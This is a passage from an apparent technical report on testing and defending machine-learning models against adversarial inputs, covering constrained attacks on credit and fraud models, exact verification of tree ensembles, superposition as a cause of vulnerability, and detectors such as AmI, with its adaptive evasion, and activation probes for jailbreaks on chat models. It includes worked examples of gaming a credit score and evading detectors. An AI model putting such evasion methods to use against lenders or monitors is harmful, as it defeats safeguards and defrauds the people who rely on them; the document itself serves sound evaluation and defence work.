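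Separate ranges are not enough when features depend on one another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four types of constraint: features the attacker cannot change, upper and lower bounds, data types such as whole numbers or categories, and numerical relations between features. A loan's monthly instalment, for example, follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

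instalment = amount · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of £10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of £332.14. If an attack algorithm lowers the instalment to £300 and leaves the other values alone, the lender's software can reject the record before the model processes it.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The refused applicant has a score of −1.0 and needs one more point. The weights are 2, −3 and 1, and the smallest change that adds this point depends on how the assessor measures size. In Euclidean distance, it is 1/√14, or about 0.27, which means raising income by 0.14, lowering utilisation by 0.21 and adding 0.07 to years at address. If every feature may move by the same amount, a change of 1/6, or about 0.17, in each is enough, because the three effects add up to 2/6 + 3/6 + 1/6 = 1. If only utilisation can change, it has to fall by 1/3.

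The cost of an attack depends on the price of changing each feature as well as on these distances. Suppose that moving balances costs £60 for each standard deviation of utilisation, and that forging a payslip costs £500 for each standard deviation of income, including the risk of prosecution. An applicant can then get approved for £20 by lowering utilisation by a third of a standard deviation, or for £250 by raising income by half of one. If the lender starts to collect balance data from every other lender, moving balances no longer helps, and the cost of the cheapest attack rises from £20 to £250 although the model has not changed.

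An assessor can repeat the calculation for the whole population. If the three features follow normal distributions, about 21% of refused applicants have scores between −1 and 0. All of them could get approval by lowering their recorded utilisation by a third of a standard deviation or less.

### Turning trees into constraints

A tree ensemble's output is constant within each region of its input space, so the assessor has no useful gradient to follow and must search for the nearest region with a different decision. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) formulates this search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

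In a simple example, two small trees use only utilisation, measured here as a fraction of the credit limit, from 0 to 1. Tree 1 gives +0.4 below 0.50 and −0.4 otherwise. Tree 2 gives −0.3 below 0.52 and +0.6 otherwise. The lender adds the two numbers and approves if the total is at least 0. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.515 gets a total of −0.7, so the lender refuses the application.

Each split becomes a variable that is either 0 or 1. Let p₁ be 1 if utilisation is below 0.50, and p₂ be 1 if it is below 0.52. A value below 0.50 is also below 0.52, so the program includes the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂. Each leaf also has a variable, and further constraints ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is active and that it agrees with the splits above it. These trees have one split each, so the leaf variables are simply p₁, 1 − p₁, p₂ and 1 − p₂. Approval requires

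0.4p₁ − 0.4(1 − p₁) − 0.3p₂ + 0.6(1 − p₂) ≥ 0, or 0.2 + 0.8p₁ − 0.9p₂ ≥ 0

The quantity to minimise is the change in utilisation, which for this applicant is 0.005 + 0.015p₁ − 0.005p₂. The consistent combinations are:

| p₁ | p₂ | Utilisation | Score | Decision | Change from 0.515 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | below 0.50 | +0.1 | approve | just over 0.015 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 to 0.52 | −0.7 | refuse | 0 |
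| 0 | 0 | 0.52 or more | +0.2 | approve | 0.005 |

The solver returns the last row, in which the applicant gets the loan by borrowing slightly more. If the threat model instead allows only decreases of at most 0.01, utilisation stays between 0.505 and 0.515, so p₁ must be 0 and p₂ must be 1, which leads to a refusal. The solver then reports that the program has no solution, which proves that no permitted change reverses the decision.

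Real ensembles have thousands of splits, so instead of listing every combination, the solver discards groups of them that cannot beat the best answer so far. The assessor can weight changes to each feature differently and add linear constraints, such as requiring an applicant to have exactly one type of employment.

### Glitches

The two trees refuse applicants with utilisation between 0.50 and 0.52 but approve those on either side. No sensible lender would want this rule, and it appears only when the trees are added together, since each tree alone has a single cut-off. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a pattern a glitch. Their definition takes three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which differ in only one feature and have increasing values of it. The output at x must be lower than at both neighbours or higher than at both. The three inputs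 form an α-glitch if

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻) ≥ α

At utilisations of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, the scores are +0.1, −0.7 and +0.2. The smaller of the two jumps is 0.8, and the first and last utilisations are 0.04 apart, so the glitch has a magnitude of 0.8 / 0.04 = 20.

Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch requires splits on the same feature in two different trees. That is too strict, because a single tree that splits on utilisation at both 0.50 and 0.52 can produce the same band of refusals. Their proof supports only the weaker condition that the ensemble has two different split points on the same feature. They also prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even when no tree is deeper than four levels, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

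The researchers extended the mixed-integer program to search for all three inputs at once and found glitches in most models. Across the whole input space, each of 15 benchmark models had a glitch in at least one feature, and a bankruptcy model had glitches in all 16 features. Glitches were much rarer near real cases. Searches near 2,200 test points for a model with 60 trees found 34 glitches, compared with 258 places where a small change reversed the decision. Two models with about 1,000 trees had no glitches near the sampled points.

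In one example, a model predicts whether a breast mass is malignant. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted probability fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the record also gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The model does have this flaw, but no patient could have this exact record. A search over the whole input space therefore needs to exclude impossible inputs.

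### What exact verification costs

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the decision is also NP-complete, but their solver handled ordinary models in acceptable time. They tested it on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests misclassified only 0.20% to 0.25% of test images, but took smaller changes to fool than the other types of model, including a neural network.

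To make the boosted trees more robust, the researchers then trained them on more than 11 million altered images, each with up to 28 of its 784 pixels changed. The new model withstood changes to more pixels than any other model in the comparison. But smaller changes than before could fool it when size was measured in any of three other ways, including Euclidean distance. The new model was also much harder to check, and the solver had not finished any case after a day.

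Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured verification times for random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, on datasets that included German credit applications and online payments. The time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth as many trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000. An assessor can also save time by checking only whether a change within a fixed bound reverses the decision, which is potentially much easier than finding the smallest change that does. If the solver runs out of time, the best attack it has found still gives an upper limit on the size of that smallest change.

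These calculations start from one applicant at a time, so a proof for a thousand past applicants does not cover the next one. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead search the whole input space for pairs of inputs that differ only in chosen features but have very different scores. They count the regions that contain an input from at least one such pair. If utilisation is the chosen feature and a gap of 0.5 counts as large, all three regions of the two-tree model qualify. Their tool estimates the count within a set margin of error, and they tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees. The count fell when they trained models with stronger complexity penalties, as it should if it measures instability. But the count gives every region equal weight, including those that no applicant will ever fall into.

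### Attacks that produce valid records

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the apparent robustness of fraud and credit models depends on how constraints are handled. Their main attack uses a neural network's gradients to change standardised features by up to 0.1 in ten steps. They ran it without constraints and then discarded the invalid records. In another version, they repaired the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment or restoring a single card type. In the last version, they also froze features the attacker can't control, such as credit bureau records.

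The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the network's decision, averaged over three runs.

| Handling of constraints | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS online payments | Sparkov simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Record repaired after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repaired, with some features frozen | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

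The attack on the loan model wasted its effort on impossible loans, so discarding invalid records without doing anything else would make the model wrongly seem almost impossible to fool. Freezing features increased the number of valid attacks on this model, because the borrower's own features were enough to reverse decisions and the freeze kept the attack from breaking other rules. With repairs alone, 73% of the changed decisions came from valid records, so the attack reversed about 2,830 decisions in total, almost the same number as with the freeze. But on the online payments, the freeze removed nearly all the successful attacks, because the model relied largely on features that a fraudster cannot change.

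Ignoring constraints can also make a model look much weaker than it is. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model ranks rare fraud above genuine payments. On the simulated card payments, the unconstrained attack reduced it from 0.626 to 0.005, but none of the altered payments were valid.

The benchmark provides less evidence about tree ensembles, although lenders and payment companies use them widely. The gradient attack does not work on them, so Zeng and colleagues used one that needs only the model's outputs, and ran it only without constraints or with invalid records discarded afterwards. On the online payments data, the neural network was the most robust of three models in the unconstrained test and the boosted trees the least, but discarding invalid records reversed their positions. Neither test measures how the trees would fare against an attacker who builds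 valid records from the start. The mixed-integer method could measure this, at least for constraints it can express. The instalment formula is not linear in the interest rate, so it would have to be approximated, or the rate and term held fixed.

### Training on manipulated applications

Developers often try to make a model more robust through adversarial training, which adds manipulated records with their correct labels to the training data. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 396,030 loans from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club. The study trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a more complex type of neural network). Attacks could alter only six features, including income, debt-to-income ratio, credit utilisation and the purpose of the loan.

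The study used four attacks. FGSM takes one step of fixed size in the direction given by the gradient's signs, and PGD takes many smaller steps within the same limit. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, without using gradients. The models had AUCs of about 0.90 on unaltered loans and between 0.855 and 0.878 under attack.

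Training on FGSM records raised the transformer's AUC on FGSM attacks to 0.980, well above its 0.905 on unaltered loans before this training. Manipulated applications should not be easier to classify than honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model partly learned to recognise the fixed size of the alteration. Their results suggest another reason. The original transformer correctly classified 84.0% of borrowers who repaid, both with and without the attack, so the attack seems to have altered only the records of borrowers who defaulted. If so, the alteration was itself a sign of default that the model could use as a shortcut. A real applicant could avoid detection by making a smaller change, and some borrowers who exaggerate their income still repay.

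Adversarial training helped less against other attacks. It raised the same transformer's AUC against DeepFool from 0.856 to 0.894, but slightly lowered its AUC against salt-and-pepper noise, from 0.864 to 0.858. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results, with AUCs of 0.979 against FGSM, 0.917 against DeepFool and 0.875 against the noise. The general pattern held on a smaller set of loans from another platform, Prosper, although the models' AUCs there were only about 0.70 on unaltered loans.

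Adversarial training can improve a model's accuracy under an attack that was not used in training. Simonetto and colleagues trained networks on PGD attacks and tested them with a stronger method that respects constraints. On loans that should have been rejected, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 63.0%. But another network's accuracy on unaltered loans of this kind fell from 67.4% to 0%, so developers also need to check accuracy on unaltered data.

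### Proofs, failed attacks and attribution rankings

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, an older gradient attack did not change a credit network's accuracy of 68.3%. Their improved gradient attack, with the same limits on changes, reduced it to 0.2%. On a dataset of network traffic, no gradient attack fooled any of five neural networks. A method that repeatedly varies records and keeps the most promising ones was more successful, but its results depended on how long it ran. One network kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 rounds but fell to zero after 1,000. Two others withstood 1,000 rounds, which is better evidence of robustness than withstanding 100 but does not rule out a more effective attack.

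A proof covers every permitted change, including attacks not yet invented. It remains valid if the assessor leaves out a constraint such as the instalment formula, because the solver has then checked impossible records as well as possible ones. An attack found without that constraint may rely on an impossible record, so the assessor has to check whether an applicant could submit it. The proof does not show that the original decision was right, and it does not cover an attacker who can change more than the threat model allows. It also needs repeating whenever the developer retrains the model.

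Attributions describe how an applicant's current values led to the score, whereas an attacker wants to know how the score would respond to different values. Suppose another applicant to the lender with the linear score has an income of −0.5 and average values for utilisation and years at address. The score is −1.0, and the Shapley values attribute all of it to income and none to utilisation, because utilisation is at its average. Yet lowering utilisation by 1/3 would reverse the decision, while income would have to rise by 1/2. An attribution ranking can still help an assessor choose what to test first, particularly where features with high average attributions are also easy to change.

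## What a neural network's representations reveal about its weakness to small changes

Exact verification can take too long even for tree ensembles, and the neural networks that hospitals use to read scans have millions of parameters. An assessor can run attacks on such a network, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the network is robust. The assessor can also study the network's representations, the patterns of activations in its hidden layers, for signs that a small change to the input could have a large effect on the output.

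### Overlapping directions

Researchers who study representations use the word "feature" for a property that a network has encoded in a layer, such as "contains wheels". To keep these apart from input features like income, call them internal features. A common assumption is that each one corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. If internal feature i has the direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Later layers can estimate the strength of feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

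$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with 20 units can hold only 20 such directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the encoding of more features than the layer has dimensions. Some directions then have to overlap, although later layers can still recover each feature approximately.

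Suppose a layer in a fraud detector has two units and encodes three features as directions. In two dimensions, three directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Let "new device" have the direction (1, 0) and "foreign merchant" the direction (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. Their dot product is 0.5, so pushing the activations by 0.4 along "foreign merchant" raises the estimate for "new device" by 0.2, although the customer has not changed devices.

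Overlap between features does little harm on ordinary inputs, because most features are inactive and the network can learn a threshold that removes small estimates of a feature's strength. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.3 and overlaps by 0.1 with each of a hundred others. If two of those are fully active, with a strength of 1, they add only 0.2 to the estimate, which the threshold removes. An attacker who raises all hundred by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, which activates the feature even though each of the others has changed only slightly.

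Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference between overlapping features is a major cause of adversarial weakness in neural networks, and perhaps the main one. This would explain why image changes that fool a network look like noise, since they activate many unrelated features at once. It would also explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, if a network has to give up some of its features to reduce the overlap. If the claim is right, an assessor could measure the overlap to anticipate attacks that nobody has tried yet.

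### Experiments with known features

Gorton and Lewis first tested the claim on small networks that compress 100 input values into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks encode more features when nonzero values are rarer, so they could control superposition by changing how often nonzero values occurred. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with input changes 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per hidden unit, but dipped where the networks placed features in pairs of opposite directions.

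Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and encoded fewer features per unit. But they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more precise prediction. In their synthetic task, every input value is evidence for one of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct answer after each attack and count only genuine errors. A linear network converts the inputs into a small hidden layer through a matrix E, then computes a score for each class c by projecting the layer onto a direction w_c. To move an input from class s towards class t, the most effective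 small change is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This change alters the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes not involved in the attack. The changes found by PGD, the many-step gradient attack, closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), while random changes scored 0. When the hidden layer had as many units as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

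The researchers also trained vision transformers, a type of neural network for images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. With ten classes and two units in that layer, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. A common training penalty on large weights had a similar effect without the narrow layer. As the penalty grew, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

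These image results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat. Widening the layer seems to have changed the pattern of the attacks more than their success.

### Estimating unknown features with sparse autoencoders

In an ordinary network, nobody has a list of the internal features. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

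$$\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that the autoencoder learns to represent each input with only a few directions. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each learned direction may correspond to an internal feature.

Gorton and Lewis applied the method to versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that attacks activate more candidate features. In the network's last stage, unaltered images activated 126 on average and images altered by PGD activated 351, but images altered by the single-step attack FGSM activated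 only 128.

Both results fit the claim but could have other explanations. Adversarial training may produce simpler activations that are easier to reconstruct regardless of overlap, and an autoencoder may need more directions for any unusual image. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition alone in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make ResNet18 more robust.

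Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) obtained a more mixed result in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculated each candidate feature's share pᵢ of the total activity in the autoencoder, and from these shares an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4, so a layer with two units scores 2. If one feature has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2 and the score is about 0.6. On small networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values that the researchers computed from the networks' weights.

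Bereska and colleagues then measured how adversarial training affected networks of several types and sizes that classified images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The effective number of features rose, at most doubling, when the networks distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in some networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Even within one ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

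Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it must drop some. This might reconcile the two studies, because the ResNet18 that Gorton and Lewis examined had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes and probably had little capacity to spare. The studies also used different measures. Networks can become more robust while their measured superposition rises, so an assessor should not expect every robust network to have less superposition. Interference may still help attackers, since adversarial training could make the overlap less harmful without reducing it.

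### Fragile patterns in the data

An older explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, attributes the weakness to the data. As *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises it, networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can destroy. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs.

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this account. They altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained information useful for classifying them. Gorton and Lewis reply that their own account predicts the same result, because an attack that works through interference also activates combinations of useful features.

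A model can be vulnerable to small changes without superposition or without fragile patterns. The lender's credit score has no hidden layer, so it has no superposition, yet an applicant can fool it through utilisation, which predicts default but is easy to manipulate. The synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues has no fragile patterns, because every input value is real evidence for its class, but attacks succeeded whenever the hidden layer was too narrow. They describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial weakness but not necessary.

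To find out whether fragile patterns or interference matters more in a particular network, a researcher would have to change how much the features overlap while keeping the data and the features themselves the same. Attacks that exploit fragile patterns should still work, whereas those that exploit interference should fail. Nobody can yet make this change cleanly in a large network.

Many attacks also work on other networks trained on similar data, but this is less informative because those networks may have learned the same fragile patterns, or the data may have led them to similar arrangements of directions. Stevinson and colleagues tested the effect of the arrangement in their synthetic task. When the input values were independent, networks that differed only in their random starting values arranged the directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. When correlations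 in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% transferred.

The two accounts may also be compatible. Elimadi trained small networks on data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones representing fragile patterns. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to overlap. But the weak features were only a thirtieth as large as the strong ones, so omitting a weak feature added only 1/900 as much squared error as omitting a strong one. This made the weak features the easiest to drop, and fragile patterns in real images may be harder to drop.

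### Testing rules about human concepts

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes a test of whether a network's answer is consistent with the properties it has detected, which measures of overlap do not show. The assessor writes a rule using human-readable concepts, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and trains a linear probe for each concept on the network's activations. An ordinary attack algorithm then searches for a small change to the image that breaks the rule.

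Suppose the probes give a confidence of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal", while the network gives 0.3 for "stop sign". If we represent "and" by multiplication and "not" by subtraction from 1, the violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. The attack can follow the gradient of this number to increase it. An attack that removes "stop sign" by also removing "red" would not break the rule, because the network's answer would still be consistent with the colour it detects.

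The test can also find faults that leave the final answer unchanged. Under the rule "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", an attack succeeds if the network still outputs "stop sign" when the probe no longer detects an octagon. This would not count as a failure in an ordinary attack.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs, and that adding a condition about concepts never enlarges the set of answers that count as failures. They expect this to make the search more efficient, but they report no experiments. In practice, a violation may come from an error in the probe instead of the network. The rule also has to be true, so "If the lungs look clear, the patient does not have COVID-19" would be a bad rule for the X-ray networks, because some patients with clear lungs test positive.

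### Models that decide from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has a curved beak, then chooses the species from those predictions alone. People can inspect and correct the predicted concepts, but this does not make the model hard to fool. Sridhar (2026) found in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* that small shifts in the predicted concepts can change which species the model chooses. If the second stage is linear, an attacker who knows its weights can calculate which shifts to aim for. Training the model to resist such shifts made them harder to achieve, but stronger versions of this defence considerably lowered accuracy.

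Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared standard image classifiers with concept bottleneck versions of the same networks in *Interpretable but Fragile?* They attacked the classifiers by altering the inputs to an image generator, either shifting the numerical code for the whole picture or changing named attributes. On pictures of birds, the bottleneck model was more robust than the standard one to attacks on the code but less robust to attacks on the attributes. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks help.

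The two models differed less under random changes. The bottleneck model changed its answer more often at every strength tested, but the gap was statistically significant only when the researchers flipped five of the 15 attributes. On an easier task with ten types of object, neither model changed its answer often. All the pictures came from generators, so the results may not apply to real photographs. The study also did not test changes to individual pixels.

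### Applying the measurements to one system

Nobody has established how many effective features per unit count as safe, so a measurement of 1.5 in an X-ray network would not settle whether a hospital should use it. The number also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak penalty on activity, the count kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder, so they recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. Ordinary training choices also affect the count. In one of their tests, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, cut it by up to half.

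The candidate features may not be the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Comparing two versions of the same network is more useful. If a retrained version has much more overlap than the old one, the assessor has a reason to repeat the attack tests, but not enough evidence to conclude that the network has become weaker. An assessor with access to the weights can also read the class directions from the final layer, without an autoencoder, and calculate how an attack from one class to another should affect the remaining classes. If successful attacks follow that pattern, interference in the final layer is a plausible part of the cause. But the assessor still has to attack the network to estimate how small a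 change would reverse the decision on a particular scan, and a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change needed.

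## Flagging manipulated inputs from attributions and activations

Attack tests before deployment estimate how easily someone could fool a model, but they do not identify which inputs are attacks once the model is in use. Several kinds of detector try to flag manipulated inputs as they arrive. Most rely on the idea that a manipulated input may produce its output through unusual internal computation. When a network correctly labels a photograph "car", its internal features for wheels and windows are usually strongly active. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat until the network labels it "car", those features may be weak while many unrelated ones are slightly active, as the superposition account of attacks would predict.

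This approach cannot detect a manipulated input that is identical to an honest one. The applicant who moved part of a card balance has the same three inputs, and therefore the same attributions, as someone who repaid that part.

Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that activations can't contain information about an attack that the input lacks, because the network computes them from the input. With unlimited data and computing power, a detector that reads the whole input would do at least as well as one that reads the activations. When data and computing power are limited, as they are in practice, activations can help because a large network has already extracted patterns that a small detector could not easily learn from raw pixels or text. The attributions for the lender's score offer no such advantage, because they are just the inputs multiplied by 2, −3 and 1.

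### Classifiers trained on attributions

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built an early detector of this kind using "SHAP signatures". They collected ordinary images and made altered ones with a range of published attacks. For each image, they computed Shapley values for the units in the layer just before the class scores, because those units represent higher-level properties than pixels do. Their network for small photographs had 64 units in this layer and ten classes, so each signature had 640 numbers. They then trained a second neural network to tell the signatures of attacked images from those of ordinary ones.

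The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on the photographs and 0.967 on handwritten digits. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues left each attack out of the training data in turn. The AUCs hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. However, they counted the same algorithm with a different distance measure as a different attack, so the training data may have included similar versions of some "unknown" attacks.

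They left attacks designed to evade the detector for future work, noting that these would be difficult because an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through the SHAP calculation. That is weak protection. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, a gradient-free search fooled networks that had withstood every gradient attack.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to tabular data, using records of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices. The main model labels traffic as harmless or malicious, and an attacker alters malicious traffic to make it pass as harmless. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns from the SHAP values of unaltered malicious traffic, so it needs no examples of these attacks. It should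 reconstruct unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests manipulation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 95th or 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered records, which means accepting false alarms on about 5% or 1% of those records. They report that the detector clearly outperformed an earlier method. But the attacks in their threat model aim to fool only the main model, not the autoencoder. The autoencoder also learns only from malicious traffic, so an operator would have to measure separately how often it flags harmless traffic, which is most of the traffic on a typical network.

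### Attacks Meet Interpretability

Early results for one face recognition detector were misleading. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network should identify people by their eyes, nose and mouth. An attacked photograph still shows the original person's features, so they inferred that a network that identifies it as someone else must be relying on something other than those features.

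Their method, AmI, looks for units that respond to each facial feature. The researchers replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which units changed most. They then copied the original nose onto other faces and noted which units changed little or not at all. Units that met both conditions became the nose's "witnesses". After doing the same for other facial features, the researchers made a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses' activations and weakens those of other units. AmI runs both the original network and the second version on each photograph and flags the photograph if they give different names.

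Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of attacked images on average across seven attacks and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. An established detector, which simplifies the image and checks whether the model's answer changes, caught 55% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 23.3% of ordinary ones.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI is not robust. On untargeted attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong name, AmI's detection rate fell to 0%, below its false positive rate on ordinary photographs. The attacks kept pixel changes within a limit that AmI's developers had specified privately, about a third of the limit in most earlier work. The attacks were designed without taking AmI into account, so even an attacker who didn't know about the detector could get past it.

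Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, traced much of the disagreement to one setting, β, which controls how AmI strengthens the witnesses. The 2018 paper does not define β, which has a default value of 60. At 60, they reproduced Carlini's result but not the original one. On two versions of an attack that adds a patch to the image, AmI detected 19% and 40%, whereas the 2018 paper reported 97% and 98%. They matched the published figures by tuning β to each attack, with values from 8 to 19. With β at 5, AmI detected the examples of Carlini's attack that it had missed at 60, so they concluded that AmI could still detect this attack.

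Two of the same researchers published fuller counts in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025). They ran AmI with β at 5 on 6,705 altered images:

| Effect of the altered image on the original network | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled it | 1,320 | 0 |
| Did not fool it | 4,948 | 437 |

The 100% detection rate is weak evidence that the detector can recognize attacks, because it comes from a setting that flags 93% of all the images, including 92% of those that did not fool the network. The images that did not fool the network were failed attacks rather than ordinary photographs, so the false positive rate in normal use could differ. Ma and Ye also found, on a handful of images, that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the software framework.

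Ma and colleagues object that Carlini counted only images that had got past both versions of the network. They are right that the 0% does not measure how well AmI detects single attempts, but Carlini's result does show that an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed. For a system that unlocks a phone or approves a loan, this matters more than the single-attempt rate, unless the operator limits attempts.

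### Testing against attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attack must reverse the model's decision while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. Carlini warns against claiming that future defences are secure just because they withstand attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the detector works, including its settings, and may change anything the threat model allows.

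The history of AmI suggests further rules. The developer has to fix every setting before the test, because an operator does not know which attack is coming and cannot choose a β to suit it. The same settings have to produce both the detection rate and the false positive rate on ordinary inputs. If an attack fails, the tester should find out why. The defense also needs a threat model. The 2018 paper had none, so Carlini had to ask its authors how large a change AmI was supposed to withstand.

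A detector that adaptive attackers can evade may still be worth running if it makes attacks more expensive. Suppose the cheapest attack on the credit score costs £20 without a detector and £60 with one. Some applicants would no longer find the attack worthwhile, though anyone willing to pay £60 could still carry it out.

### Probes on activations

Developers can train a probe to detect attacks from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled attacks and ordinary inputs, save the activations h from one or more layers, and train the probe on them. A linear probe's score is w·h + b, where w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. With weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −0.5, and activations of 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. The operator raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

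Probes add very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter language model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier needs about 8 billion.

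Their study and a similar one from Google DeepMind are about the misuse of chat models. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, including jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past a model's safeguards.

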